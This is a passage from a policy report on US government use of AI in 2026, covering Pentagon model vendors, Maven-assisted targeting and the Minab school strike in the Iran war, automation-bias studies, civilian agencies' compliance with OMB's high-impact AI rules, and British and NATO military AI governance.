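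Inspectors, committees and lawyers mostly learn about problems from documents and people. None of them routinely tests each new model on classified work, so they depend on other people's tests. If an office never recorded how often its model's summaries were wrong, an inspector general could criticise the missing records but couldn't work out the error rate.

### The cost of having several vendors

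Michael said relying on one model was a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because the Pentagon would have had the same problem if its only supplier had fallen behind technically. He is right, since a supplier can also raise its prices, lose its best engineers or go out of business. The months needed to replace Claude show how vulnerable the Pentagon was.

Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that the agreements were "long overdue". She argues that users learn faster when they can compare several models' answers, because they see that the systems differ in accuracy and speed. She also wants the Pentagon to train users against automation bias. Comparing answers helps most when the models disagree. If they all misread an ambiguous report in the same way, their agreement will make an analyst more confident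 in the mistake.

More models also require more testing. Suppose the Pentagon uses three models for ten kinds of classified work, and each model has a new version every two months. Testing every version on every kind of work would take 180 evaluations a year. If testers check 200 answers in each evaluation and spend ten minutes on each answer, they would need 6,000 hours a year, the equivalent of three to four full-time staff. A hundred kinds of work would require more than 30 staff.

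The Pentagon can afford that, but few cleared people understand both AI and intelligence analysis, and CDAO's Responsible AI Division was already short of staff. The Pentagon could save effort by testing every version on a shared set of common tasks and reserving the longest tests for uses such as targeting. It could also skip some releases, although Hegseth's strategy pushes offices to adopt them quickly.

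A second vendor is useful in an emergency only if its model has already passed the tests for the job. Otherwise commanders would have to wait or use an untested model. Having more vendors also doesn't remove every form of dependence. Maven's users can now switch between models, but they still reach all of them through Palantir's software.

Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them", but he gave no figures for accuracy. Users' opinions matter, as does speed in a battle, but a fast, popular model can still be wrong more often than the one it replaced. The Pentagon had both the old and new models on its classified networks during the changeover, so it could have given them the same reports and counted the mistakes.

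## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, the day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Claude was still part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which US forces relied on from the first hours. That day a missile hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The published evidence points mainly to old target data and to commanders who went ahead without updating it, although many people immediately suspected AI.

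### How a target moves through Maven

Maven grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project to find objects in drone video. It now also analyses intelligence reports and data from satellites, radars and other sensors, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, a July 2026 commentary on the website Foreign Policy In Focus. In March the Pentagon made it a "program of record", a status meant to secure its funding. NATO has also bought a version.

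Suppose a satellite photographs a vehicle parked under trees beside an Iranian road. Image-recognition software, trained on labelled pictures, marks it as a missile launcher and records its type and location. This is a detection but not yet a target, because the vehicle may be a fuel lorry.

Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. The software has probably improved since then, but the Pentagon doesn't seem to have published newer figures.

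An analyst compares the detection with other information, such as radio signals from the same spot, and may nominate it as a target. US military doctrine then requires two checks. In vetting, intelligence staff confirm that the launcher exists and is at the location given in the file. In validation, the commander's staff confirm that attacking it would serve the campaign and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. They also compare the location with a list of protected sites, such as hospitals and schools, and estimate how many civilians each suitable weapon would put at risk. Military lawyers advise but don't make the decision.

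Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to US officials, the Pentagon had used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons for attacking them. A commander, or an officer with delegated authority, then approves or rejects the strike. Pentagon officials stress that Maven doesn't select or remove targets by itself, according to *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, in which The Yeshiva World, a small outlet, summarizes Bloomberg's reporting. After the strike, analysts assess the damage.

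Accounts of Claude's role in this process differ. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* doesn't blame Claude for the school strike. But The Decoder, a technology news site, writes that Claude "suggested roughly 1,000 targets on day one". If a language model read hundreds of intelligence reports and listed places that deserve a closer look, a journalist could fairly describe that list either way. Safety depends on how much work staff did between receiving a suggestion and approving a strike, which neither account covers.

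Fixed sites, such as naval bases, can be on the strike list without AI having detected them. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of potential targets, each with a "basic encyclopedia" entry, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* Some entries are years old. Officers are expected to check these against newer pictures or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*.

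### The pace of the strikes

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by the end of the first month. According to the Foreign Policy In Focus commentary, the US carried out 13,500 strikes in total, almost all of them supported by Maven. The two totals may not be comparable, since one target can be struck several times and O'Connor's figure covers both US and Israeli forces.

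If a single team had handled a thousand targets in 24 hours, one after another, it would have had 86 seconds for each. In practice, headquarters have several teams working in parallel. The Pentagon hasn't published how many it used, but assuming 20 teams worked around the clock, each would have had about 29 minutes per target. Over the whole month, the average was about 430 targets a day, which would have given the same 20 teams a little over an hour for each.

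These averages don't show how long officers spent on any particular target. Planners prepare many opening-day targets weeks or years in advance, so some files may have had days of review before the war. A launcher that had just appeared and was due to move soon may have had only a few minutes. If Maven records how long officers had each file open before approving it, the Pentagon could settle the question by publishing those times.

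Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow, but he gave no figures. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, said in March that AI tools help leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

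Speed clearly matters against a mobile launcher, but much less against a building, which cannot move. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Delaying strikes on the fixed sites with the oldest files by a day or two would therefore have done the campaign little harm, except where surprise was essential.

### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School stood beside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, in a building that had once been part of the base. Satellite images analysed by The Washington Post show that the school had separate entrances by early 2016, and an outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). On February 28, at least six precise strikes hit the compound and a seventh appears to have hit the school directly, Newswav reports. According to *U.N.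 Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026), the weapon was a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that only the United States was firing in this war.

Counts of the dead differ, and most come from Iranian sources:

| Count | Who gave it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 156, including 120 schoolchildren | the prosecutor in Minab | Shalev |
| 157, including 123 children | independent investigators | Shalev |
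| 168, most of them children | Iranian state media | AP |
| at least 175 | Iranian authorities | Human Rights Watch |

AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that there has been no final accounting. Human Rights Watch (2026) reviewed lists of the dead and matched some names with details on body bags and caskets. This supports the lists but does not confirm any of the totals.

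Human Rights Watch also describes press reports of a preliminary US finding that officers at Central Command created the strike coordinates from outdated DIA data. The New York Times adds that Iran's navy had not been a priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea. That may explain why nobody had updated the data.

At least one analyst flagged the change in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises, but the people who needed the note never saw it because the military's systems weren't connected to each other. The military therefore used the wrong data.

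Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the databases also contained more general warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was badly out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed them. Two of his sources said commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes the warnings as repeated. All of this rests on anonymous officials, although several news organisations have reported similar failures.

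### What the United Nations and the Pentagon concluded

In September a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that US forces were responsible. It concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile meant for the base next door. The mission found no evidence of military use and considered the building clearly identifiable as civilian.

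AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the mission also found that the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. In the press accounts, the main problem was instead an old database entry. Both could be true, since a report that a commander was at "the naval base" might have led officers to a file that still listed the school as one of the base's buildings.

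The laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The mission found that the United States had breached this duty. It also concluded that the United States had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and had acted recklessly, and that the strike was therefore a war crime. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) disputes the mission's legal reasoning, though its author has "no doubt" that both the United States and Israel committed war crimes in the conflict. The mission did not have the Pentagon's findings, and the United States didn't answer its requests for information.

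The White House and the State Department rejected the report. Trump had at first blamed Iran for the strike, then said he wasn't certain, and then said he would accept the Pentagon's results, according to KTNV, a Las Vegas television station. In June he said an investigation had shown that "nobody" attacked the school on purpose. That is compatible with the press accounts, since an officer who mistook the school for a naval building would not have meant to attack a school.

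The Pentagon had still not released its findings as of November 26, according to O'Connor. In May, Cooper said that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026), and he testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. Central Command had by then had the investigating officer's report for a month. A US official told Cohen that the delay was due to the complexity of the case, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

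### Whether AI played a part

The New York Times reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI models, data-crunching programs or other technical means of gathering intelligence were to blame. Semafor's sources blamed people, and Semafor called the early speculation about AI wrong.

O'Connor, however, writes that media reports attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and "an over-reliance on AI". His article doesn't identify any mistake an AI system made about the school. Over-reliance could also mean several things. Officers might have trusted a recommendation from Claude, or they might have assumed that Maven would flag any problem with the site. In the second case, they could have over-relied on AI even if no model produced anything false.

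Maven probably handled the target at some stage if it supported almost all US strikes, but it could have processed the target's file without choosing the target. No published evidence shows that image recognition mistook the school for a military building, or that Claude suggested it as a target. The reported cause was an old database entry, which could have led to the same strike in 2003, before Maven existed.

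Anthropic can't tell whether Claude handled the Minab target, because it can't see what users enter into Claude Gov. The Pentagon's records might show whether it did. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth in March to ask how much the military had used AI in the strikes, according to Semafor.

The Tomahawk used at Minab was sent to coordinates that officers took from a database, and better image recognition in the missile would not fix errors in that database. Some commentary has blurred the difference between this case and drones that recognise targets in flight. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that Minab exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. That danger is real, but it applies to drones of that kind.

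### Experiments on trusting a machine's advice

Even if AI had no part in the Minab strike, a person who approves hundreds of AI-assisted targets could easily stop checking them. Researchers have tested for this automation bias in settings that resemble targeting.

The largest such study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), is by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who have both worked at the Pentagon. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants made a first choice, then might receive a suggestion, described as coming from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers also varied how competent the adviser was supposed to be.

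How much people relied on AI advice depended heavily on how much they knew about AI. Those with the least experience were slightly inclined to reject it, while those who knew a little relied on it too much. This overreliance levelled off among people who knew the most. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course could make things worse by moving them from suspicion to overconfidence. The Pentagon's planned "very basic" AI training should therefore include practice at catching a system's mistakes.

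*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) examined a decision closer to military targeting. In two experiments, more than 500 people saw a rapid series of aerial pictures of enemies and civilians, then had to identify one of the pictures from memory and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, people usually changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

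The participants, like those in Horowitz and Kahn's study, were students and members of the public. Targeting officers should do better because they have more training, more information and usually more than a few seconds to decide. But they are also more tired, under pressure from superiors, and used to a system that is right most of the time, which builds trust and makes its rare mistakes harder to catch. The robot's advice was random, and participants would have found it easier to distrust if they had learned how often it was wrong.

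Both experiments tested whether people follow wrong advice. Press accounts of Minab describe a different mistake, in which nobody looked for information that was missing from the file. An officer who resisted every bad suggestion in Holbrook's experiment might still have approved the school as a target.

### What human approval means at this speed

As far as anyone knows, people made the important decisions about Minab. Officers created the coordinates and commanders bypassed the warnings. Somebody also approved the strike, so a rule requiring human approval for every attack would have changed nothing.

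Such a rule is still useful because it keeps a person legally responsible and gives that person the chance to refuse. But it doesn't specify what the person must look at, or for how long. Directive 3000.09, which is under revision, has the same weakness in its phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive also applies only to autonomous weapons, not to software like Maven that prepares targets for people to approve.

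Small differences in the quality of review add up over a campaign of this size. Suppose 1% of 13,000 proposed targets were civilian sites, a figure invented for illustration that could be far higher than the true one. Reviewers who caught 90% of those 130 mistakes would miss 13, while hurried reviewers who caught half would miss 65. Both reviews would count as human approval.

Lack of time doesn't fully explain what happened in Minab. The play area had been visible in free public imagery for nine years. If comparing a fixed site with a recent picture takes five minutes, which is a guess, 20 analysts could check 1,000 sites in a little over four hours. Some sites would take much longer, and an analyst might not recognise a playground from above. Still, this is little work for a military that had planned the attack in advance.

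A more useful rule would require a specific check before a strike. For example, it could block officers from approving a fixed target until someone had compared it with imagery from the past 90 days and signed the result. A commander could override the block in an emergency but would have to record the reason. The databases already contained warnings about old intelligence, but commanders could bypass the warnings too easily.

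The Foreign Policy In Focus commentary proposes a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm, and objects that no rule requires them. Commanders whose troops were under fire would find it hard to accept a pause across a whole war, but much easier to accept one limited to targets of the same type, in this case fixed sites with old files. That narrower pause might have prevented another strike like the one at Minab.

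### The case for more AI in targeting

AI might have saved the school. A program that compared every entry in the target database with recent satellite images could have detected the separate entrances and the play area, without the fatigue that human reviewers feel after hundreds of entries. A language model might have found the analyst's 2019 note if the systems had been connected. People also had years to check the images and find the note, but they did neither.

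Since February, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World. The software can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also use more public information about civilian activity near targets and review planned targets more thoroughly before a strike. These changes are sensible, but Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases, so an error it flags could reappear in a later target list unless someone fixes the original entry.

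Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, thinks militaries could get much more from AI. He told O'Connor that AI tools lack features for preventing civilian harm because militaries "rarely ask" for them. In his experience, civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that copies existing procedures can make the same errors faster. He thinks checking the results matters more than whether a human or a machine makes the decision.

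The historical evidence so far doesn't support the claim that AI makes war safer for civilians, and anyone who makes that claim should be able to cite a campaign in which it did. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, which records civilian casualties, examined the military's early use of AI in Somalia. It found that civilian harm increased after AI was introduced, and it found no evidence that AI had reduced that harm. This doesn't prove that AI caused the increase, because Trump loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, which could have raised the toll by itself. The early software was also much weaker than today's.

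The Pentagon could test the claim with records it may already have. For every target, it would need the age of the intelligence, what Maven recommended or flagged, how long people reviewed the file, whether they overruled the software, and what the strike hit. Analysts could then compare the rate of civilian harm for similar targets before and after the changes to Maven. Raw totals would be misleading, because a safer system that allows three times as many strikes can still lead to more civilian deaths.

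An experiment would give a faster answer. Testers could put 50 known mistakes, such as former barracks that are now schools, into a list of 1,000 old targets and have serving targeting teams review it at a wartime pace. Some teams would work without Maven's new warnings, some with them, and some with a version that missed half the mistakes. The last group would show whether officers stop looking for problems that the software hasn't flagged. Testers should also count false alarms, because tired officers would soon learn to dismiss the warnings if Maven flagged 300 targets and only 50 were wrong.

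Measuring harm in a real campaign requires investigating it, and the Pentagon has become worse at this. WBHM's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* reports that Hegseth dramatically scaled back a special office Congress had created to prevent the accidental targeting of civilians. Cohen reports that after Minab, military leaders didn't order the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which DIA analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official told him that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage, but other sources said both could have run at the same time. Those sources also said that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what the investigators learned from their interviews, although the information could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes avoid mistakes.

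## High-impact AI in civilian agencies

Civilian agencies, unlike the Pentagon, publish a yearly list of the AI tools their staff use, as they are required to do. Since April 2026, they have also had to follow a set of safety practices for the tools that most affect people's rights and safety, or stop using those tools. Russell Vought, who runs the White House budget office (the Office of Management and Budget, or OMB), set out both requirements in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum usually called M-25-21.

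### Which uses count as high-impact

AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. This includes effects on civil liberties, health, critical infrastructure, and access to credit, housing or public services. The memorandum also lists 15 uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, deciding on benefits and screening job applicants. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can disagree.

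A tool can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision, but "principal basis" leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Suppose software ranks 1,000 job applicants and a manager reads only the first 50. The software has in effect rejected the other 950, although a person chooses whom to hire. In August, the government's personnel office told agencies that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants probably isn't high-impact (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*).

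Agencies have already applied the "high-impact" label inconsistently. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) marked tools as not high-impact when their output wasn't the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, labelled similar cases high-impact. Two offices in the Justice Department gave different labels to what appears to be the same tool, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend.

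Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden administration's version of the rules, suggests asking whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. That test would cover many minor tools, but officials could apply it more consistently.

M-25-21 doesn't cover AI used as part of a national-security system, and refers agencies to other policies for such systems, such as Directive 3000.09. Intelligence agencies don't have to follow the minimum practices, and neither they nor the Pentagon has to publish an inventory. Pilot programs are also exempt from the practices if they are small, short and approved by the chief AI officer.

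### A veteran's claim for benefits

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses a tool called Automated Decision Support to help assess benefits claims. It combines machine learning, image analysis and language processing, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). Benefits decisions are on OMB's list, so the VA must presume the tool is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for them. If a former soldier claimed compensation for hearing loss, for example, the tool could overlook a 1998 hearing test on page 90 of a scanned medical file.

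M-25-21 requires seven practices, beginning with a pre-deployment test that reflects real conditions. The VA could run the tool on several hundred old claims, including some with poor scans, and count how much evidence it misses. If the VA can't inspect the model, it can query the model and study the answers, or send the vendor test data and get the results back. But in its companion memorandum on buying AI, issued the same day, OMB tells agencies to keep the data for independent evaluations away from vendors.

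The VA must also write an impact assessment that covers the tool's purpose, expected benefit and cost, data quality, effects on privacy and civil rights, and a schedule for reassessing it. Someone at the VA who took no part in developing the tool reviews the assessment and can raise concerns, but can't block the tool. An official then signs to accept the risk, which makes one named person answerable for the decision to use the tool.

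Once the tool is in use, staff must monitor it for declining performance and unlawful effects, such as rejecting more claims from one racial group. Claims officers need regular training on this tool. The VA must also provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. An officer who reads only the tool's summary won't learn about the hearing test, so oversight depends on having time to open the file. Some agencies lack that time. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, quotes an IT official at the Agriculture Department.

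Where appropriate, the last two practices require the VA to let the veteran get a timely human review and appeal, and to let users and the public send feedback. The VA can use its existing appeals process for the review and appeal. But none of the seven practices requires the VA to tell veterans that software has read their files, so this veteran might never think to ask whether the software had missed something.

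GAO gives no accuracy figures for the tool. It reports that VA officials struggled to set criteria for choosing a vendor because they had too few technical experts, and that they considered the department's standard AI contract language outdated.

### What agencies had done by the deadline

GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 3,611 uses of AI in the latest inventory, for 2025, up 105% from 1,757 in 2024. Brookings puts the rise at 69% because it starts from a higher 2024 total, which its other percentages imply was about 2,130. GovExec's 2024 figure was therefore probably an early count.

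Some of the growth comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425 mainly because it began listing research projects, but the total would have risen by about 1,000 even without NASA's increase. The trend is also several years old. GAO-25-107653, an audit published in 2025, found that AI uses at selected agencies nearly doubled from 2023 to 2024, and generative AI uses grew about ninefold.

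Agencies marked 445 uses, about 12% of the total, as high-impact. Another 110 fell into categories presumed to be high-impact, but agencies decided that they didn't qualify. Brookings found that the public records for more than 85% of the high-impact tools already in use lacked some of the required information about managing risk. It counted practices marked "in process" as missing, which seems fair for a tool that is already affecting people. Agencies may have done some of the required work without reporting it.

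Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to follow the practices. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes where they stood that month, after its reporters contacted 28 agencies.

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
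| Labor | One high-impact use; said it had paused or stopped any that fell short |
| NASA | One high-impact use, with monitoring plans unfinished and no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; the other two had no information on appeals |
| Energy | Relabelled its two deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled one use; its one deployed high-impact use didn't yet meet every requirement |
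| General Services Administration | Published an inventory without risk levels |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | No public update |

NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact tool had the proper guardrails, although its own inventory showed two of them incomplete.

An agency can have a legitimate reason to relabel a tool. The two tools at the Energy Department included versions of Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant that is rarely the main basis for a decision about anyone. Other changes are harder to defend. Brookings matched entries across two years and found 32 uses that had lost their higher-risk label, nine of them law-enforcement tools at the Justice Department. Some of the 32 help FBI field offices sort threats by urgency. If such a tool ranks a real threat too low, an agent may review it too late.

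The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses. In September its inspector general concluded that the agency needed to classify such uses better and to set up an AI governance board (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*). An agency that reports no high-impact uses may therefore not have looked carefully for them.

A chief AI officer can give a particular tool a written waiver from a required practice, as under the 2024 White House framework for national security. The officer must review each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) repeats the duty to report waivers. FedScoop found hardly any waivers. The clearest example was at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Energy Department had waived independent review for a document-search tool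 even though it didn't consider the tool high-impact.

M-25-21 doesn't provide for extensions, so an agency that wasn't ready had to waive a practice or stop using the tool. There were few waivers. With so many incomplete records and five departments silent, it seems more likely that some tools stayed in use without the required practices or a waiver than that most agencies complied.

### Immigration enforcement

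Agents of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and match their faces against a database. OMB's list of high-impact AI uses includes biometric identification by law enforcement. A wrong match could lead agents to detain the wrong person on the spot, and a later appeal would be little help.

DHS published an inventory in January 2026 but did not publish an update by the April deadline. By then, a shutdown had affected much of the department for more than 50 days. Darrell West of Brookings told FedScoop that the shutdown was no excuse, because agencies had known about the deadline for a year.

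GAO found in February that DHS's January AI inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). The article adds that the entries give little detail on how well enforcement tools perform. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argued in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards. GAO's review came before the April deadline, which may explain part of the disagreement.

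That month DHS also updated its AI policy, which now lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement, including a ban on a particular use (Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*). This goes well beyond M-25-21, which allows waivers only of the practices for high-impact AI. But the memorandum doesn't ban any uses, so it does little to protect the bans in an agency's own policy.

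### Thirteen purchases

Agencies buy much of their AI, so their contracts affect what they can test later. In an April 2026 report (GAO-26-107859), GAO examined 13 purchases at the Pentagon, DHS, the VA and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole government. The sample isn't representative, but officials at all four agencies and the Commerce Department described the same six difficulties: too few technical experts, unclear rights to data, slow buying procedures, poorly defined requirements, testing, and unpredictable costs.

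Several of these difficulties involve a choice between speed and control. VA leaders said an ordinary contract can take two years to award. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) saved time by using an existing contract to buy a generative tool for drafting disaster-preparation plans, but couldn't require the vendor to test improvements to it. The Pentagon initially funded Maven without well-defined requirements to get it quickly. Officials later found they couldn't hold vendors to account for what they delivered, and began adding performance measures to new contracts.

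Cost alone was sometimes enough reason to reject a proposal. The Army turned down one for targeting software on its new infantry combat vehicle that would have cost about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet.

GAO also describes two tools that fell short. The VA dropped one that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts before it went into full service, because it didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify its cost. FEMA staff found that a model for assessing disaster damage from aerial images had trouble telling types of dwelling apart. They told the vendor but didn't document the problem, and FEMA kept the vendor for another year. DHS has since retired the model. GAO doesn't report that either tool harmed anyone.

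The VA didn't record any lessons from its failed tool either, although it had several other AI projects on suicide prevention. OMB wants agencies to share such lessons through an online repository that GSA is responsible for developing. None of the four agencies, including GSA, was ready to contribute, because their policies didn't require staff to collect lessons. All four agreed to change their policies, and DHS planned to do so by July 2026.

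### A standard clause for language models

GSA has since tried to solve some of the contract problems with a standard clause. It published a first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March and a revised one in June. The final version took effect on October 19 as a "class deviation", a policy that stands until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal regulation. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA planned to add the clause in November to its schedule contracts, which agencies across the government use to make purchases. The clause could therefore reach most agencies, though it doesn't apply to every federal contract.

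The clause lets the government test a model for truthfulness, bias and safety and suspend its use at any time. Vendors must make "reasonable efforts" to keep answers factual. They must also report within seven days any change that materially worsens a model's performance or weakens its safeguards (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). These reports are useful for testers, but an agency could rely on a worse model for a week before hearing about it.

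The clause overrides any conflicting terms of service. How closely it resembles the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause in practice will depend on which of a vendor's restrictions count as conflicting. In *‘Hallelujah’*, Will (2026) found that some commenters on the drafts were relieved by the final text but still worried about how it would work.

It covers only large language models and products built on them. It doesn't cover face-matching software such as Mobile Fortify, and it might not cover the VA's claims tool, depending on what kind of language processing the tool uses. Agencies will therefore need to write protections into the individual contracts for some of the AI that most affects people's rights.

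### What publication has changed

The civilian inventories are patchy, but outsiders can use them to check one official statement against another. Brookings found the two conflicting labels for the prison tool, and FedScoop compared NASA's assurances with its inventory entry. No one can do this for the 378 uses the Pentagon has counted, because it publishes no list of them. GAO had to consult a classified list of more than 200 defence AI activities even to choose cases for its study of purchases.

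Secrecy can't justify all of this difference. M-25-21's minimum practices still apply to the Pentagon's AI outside national-security systems. For example, software that screens applicants for a civilian job at an Army depot could be high-impact, and would then need the same tests and appeals as a similar tool at the Labor Department. But because the Pentagon is exempt from the inventory, the public can't use it to check whether the Army's software meets those requirements.

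There is some evidence that the civilian rules changed what agencies do. The VA pulled back four tools around the deadline, and the State Department retired one. The deadline may have had more effect than the publicity, because agencies had to comply or stop using the tools. The threat of having to stop also gave agencies a reason to relabel tools.

The evidence that publication itself has improved practice is weaker. GAO-24-105980, a December 2023 audit, found incomplete and inaccurate entries in most agencies' inventories, and gaps were still common more than two years later. Friedler told FedScoop that the VA's 2025 inventory gave less detail on managing risk than the previous year's. Readers therefore can no longer tell whether the VA is taking as much care as before.

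The public can also learn more from the inventories about whether an agency has tested a tool than about how well the tool performed. Auditors uncovered FEMA's problem with dwellings by interviewing staff. For the benefits tool, the VA could publish how often reviewers overturn decisions on appeal, with separate figures for claims the software assessed and similar claims it didn't.

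## Britain and NATO

Britain and NATO are also bringing AI into intelligence work and targeting. Britain has one directive on AI for its whole Ministry of Defence. NATO has a set of shared principles and, since 2025, its own version of the Maven Smart System. Comparing them with the Pentagon helps to show which problems come from American politics and which probably arise wherever armed forces buy AI.

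### Who approves military AI in Britain

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, covers everything from target recognition to language models in human resources. It excludes common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot when their output carries little risk. Much of JSP 936 is compulsory, unlike the Pentagon's Responsible AI tenets, because staff have to follow any rule worded with "must". But its cover note calls it an "aiming point or ideal end state", and teams that can't yet comply should plan how they will.

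Each main part of the ministry, such as the Army, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to make sure its AI projects have suitable checks. Each part's executive board must also send a yearly statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to the Second Permanent Under-Secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants. If a research laboratory handed an AI summariser to an Army intelligence office, the Army's Responsible AI Senior Officer would have to understand and accept the risk of using it. Summaries made with it would have to state that AI helped produce them.

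Every use of AI gets one of five risk grades, based on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Critical and severe risks go to the Second Permanent Under-Secretary, or in exceptional cases to ministers. Major risks go to a defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments. The organisation itself can approve moderate and minor risks.

Teams grade the risk that would remain with all safeguards "in place and working as intended", which could lower the grade a lot. A team might grade a target-recommendation tool as moderate risk because an officer checks every recommendation, and then approve it locally. If tired officers miss half the errors, the true risk is much higher. Weapons and contentious uses get "special attention", but teams must refer them to the ministry's AI policy unit only if the risk is high enough, so too low a grade could keep these from central review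 too.

The ministry also requires "meaningful human control" over AI, through human involvement that suits the context. The phrase is about as vague as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the policy may be changing. In 2026 the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reported that ministers were re-examining whether humans must always choose targets. Some officials wanted to let machines decide in exceptional circumstances.

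### What a safety case must contain

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Under JSP 936, a team must define the conditions in which the AI is meant to work. For software that spots vehicles from a drone, these might be daylight, clear weather and a certain range of heights. The team must then analyse how the AI could fail, including through bad data, and add any new hazards to the safety case for the whole drone.

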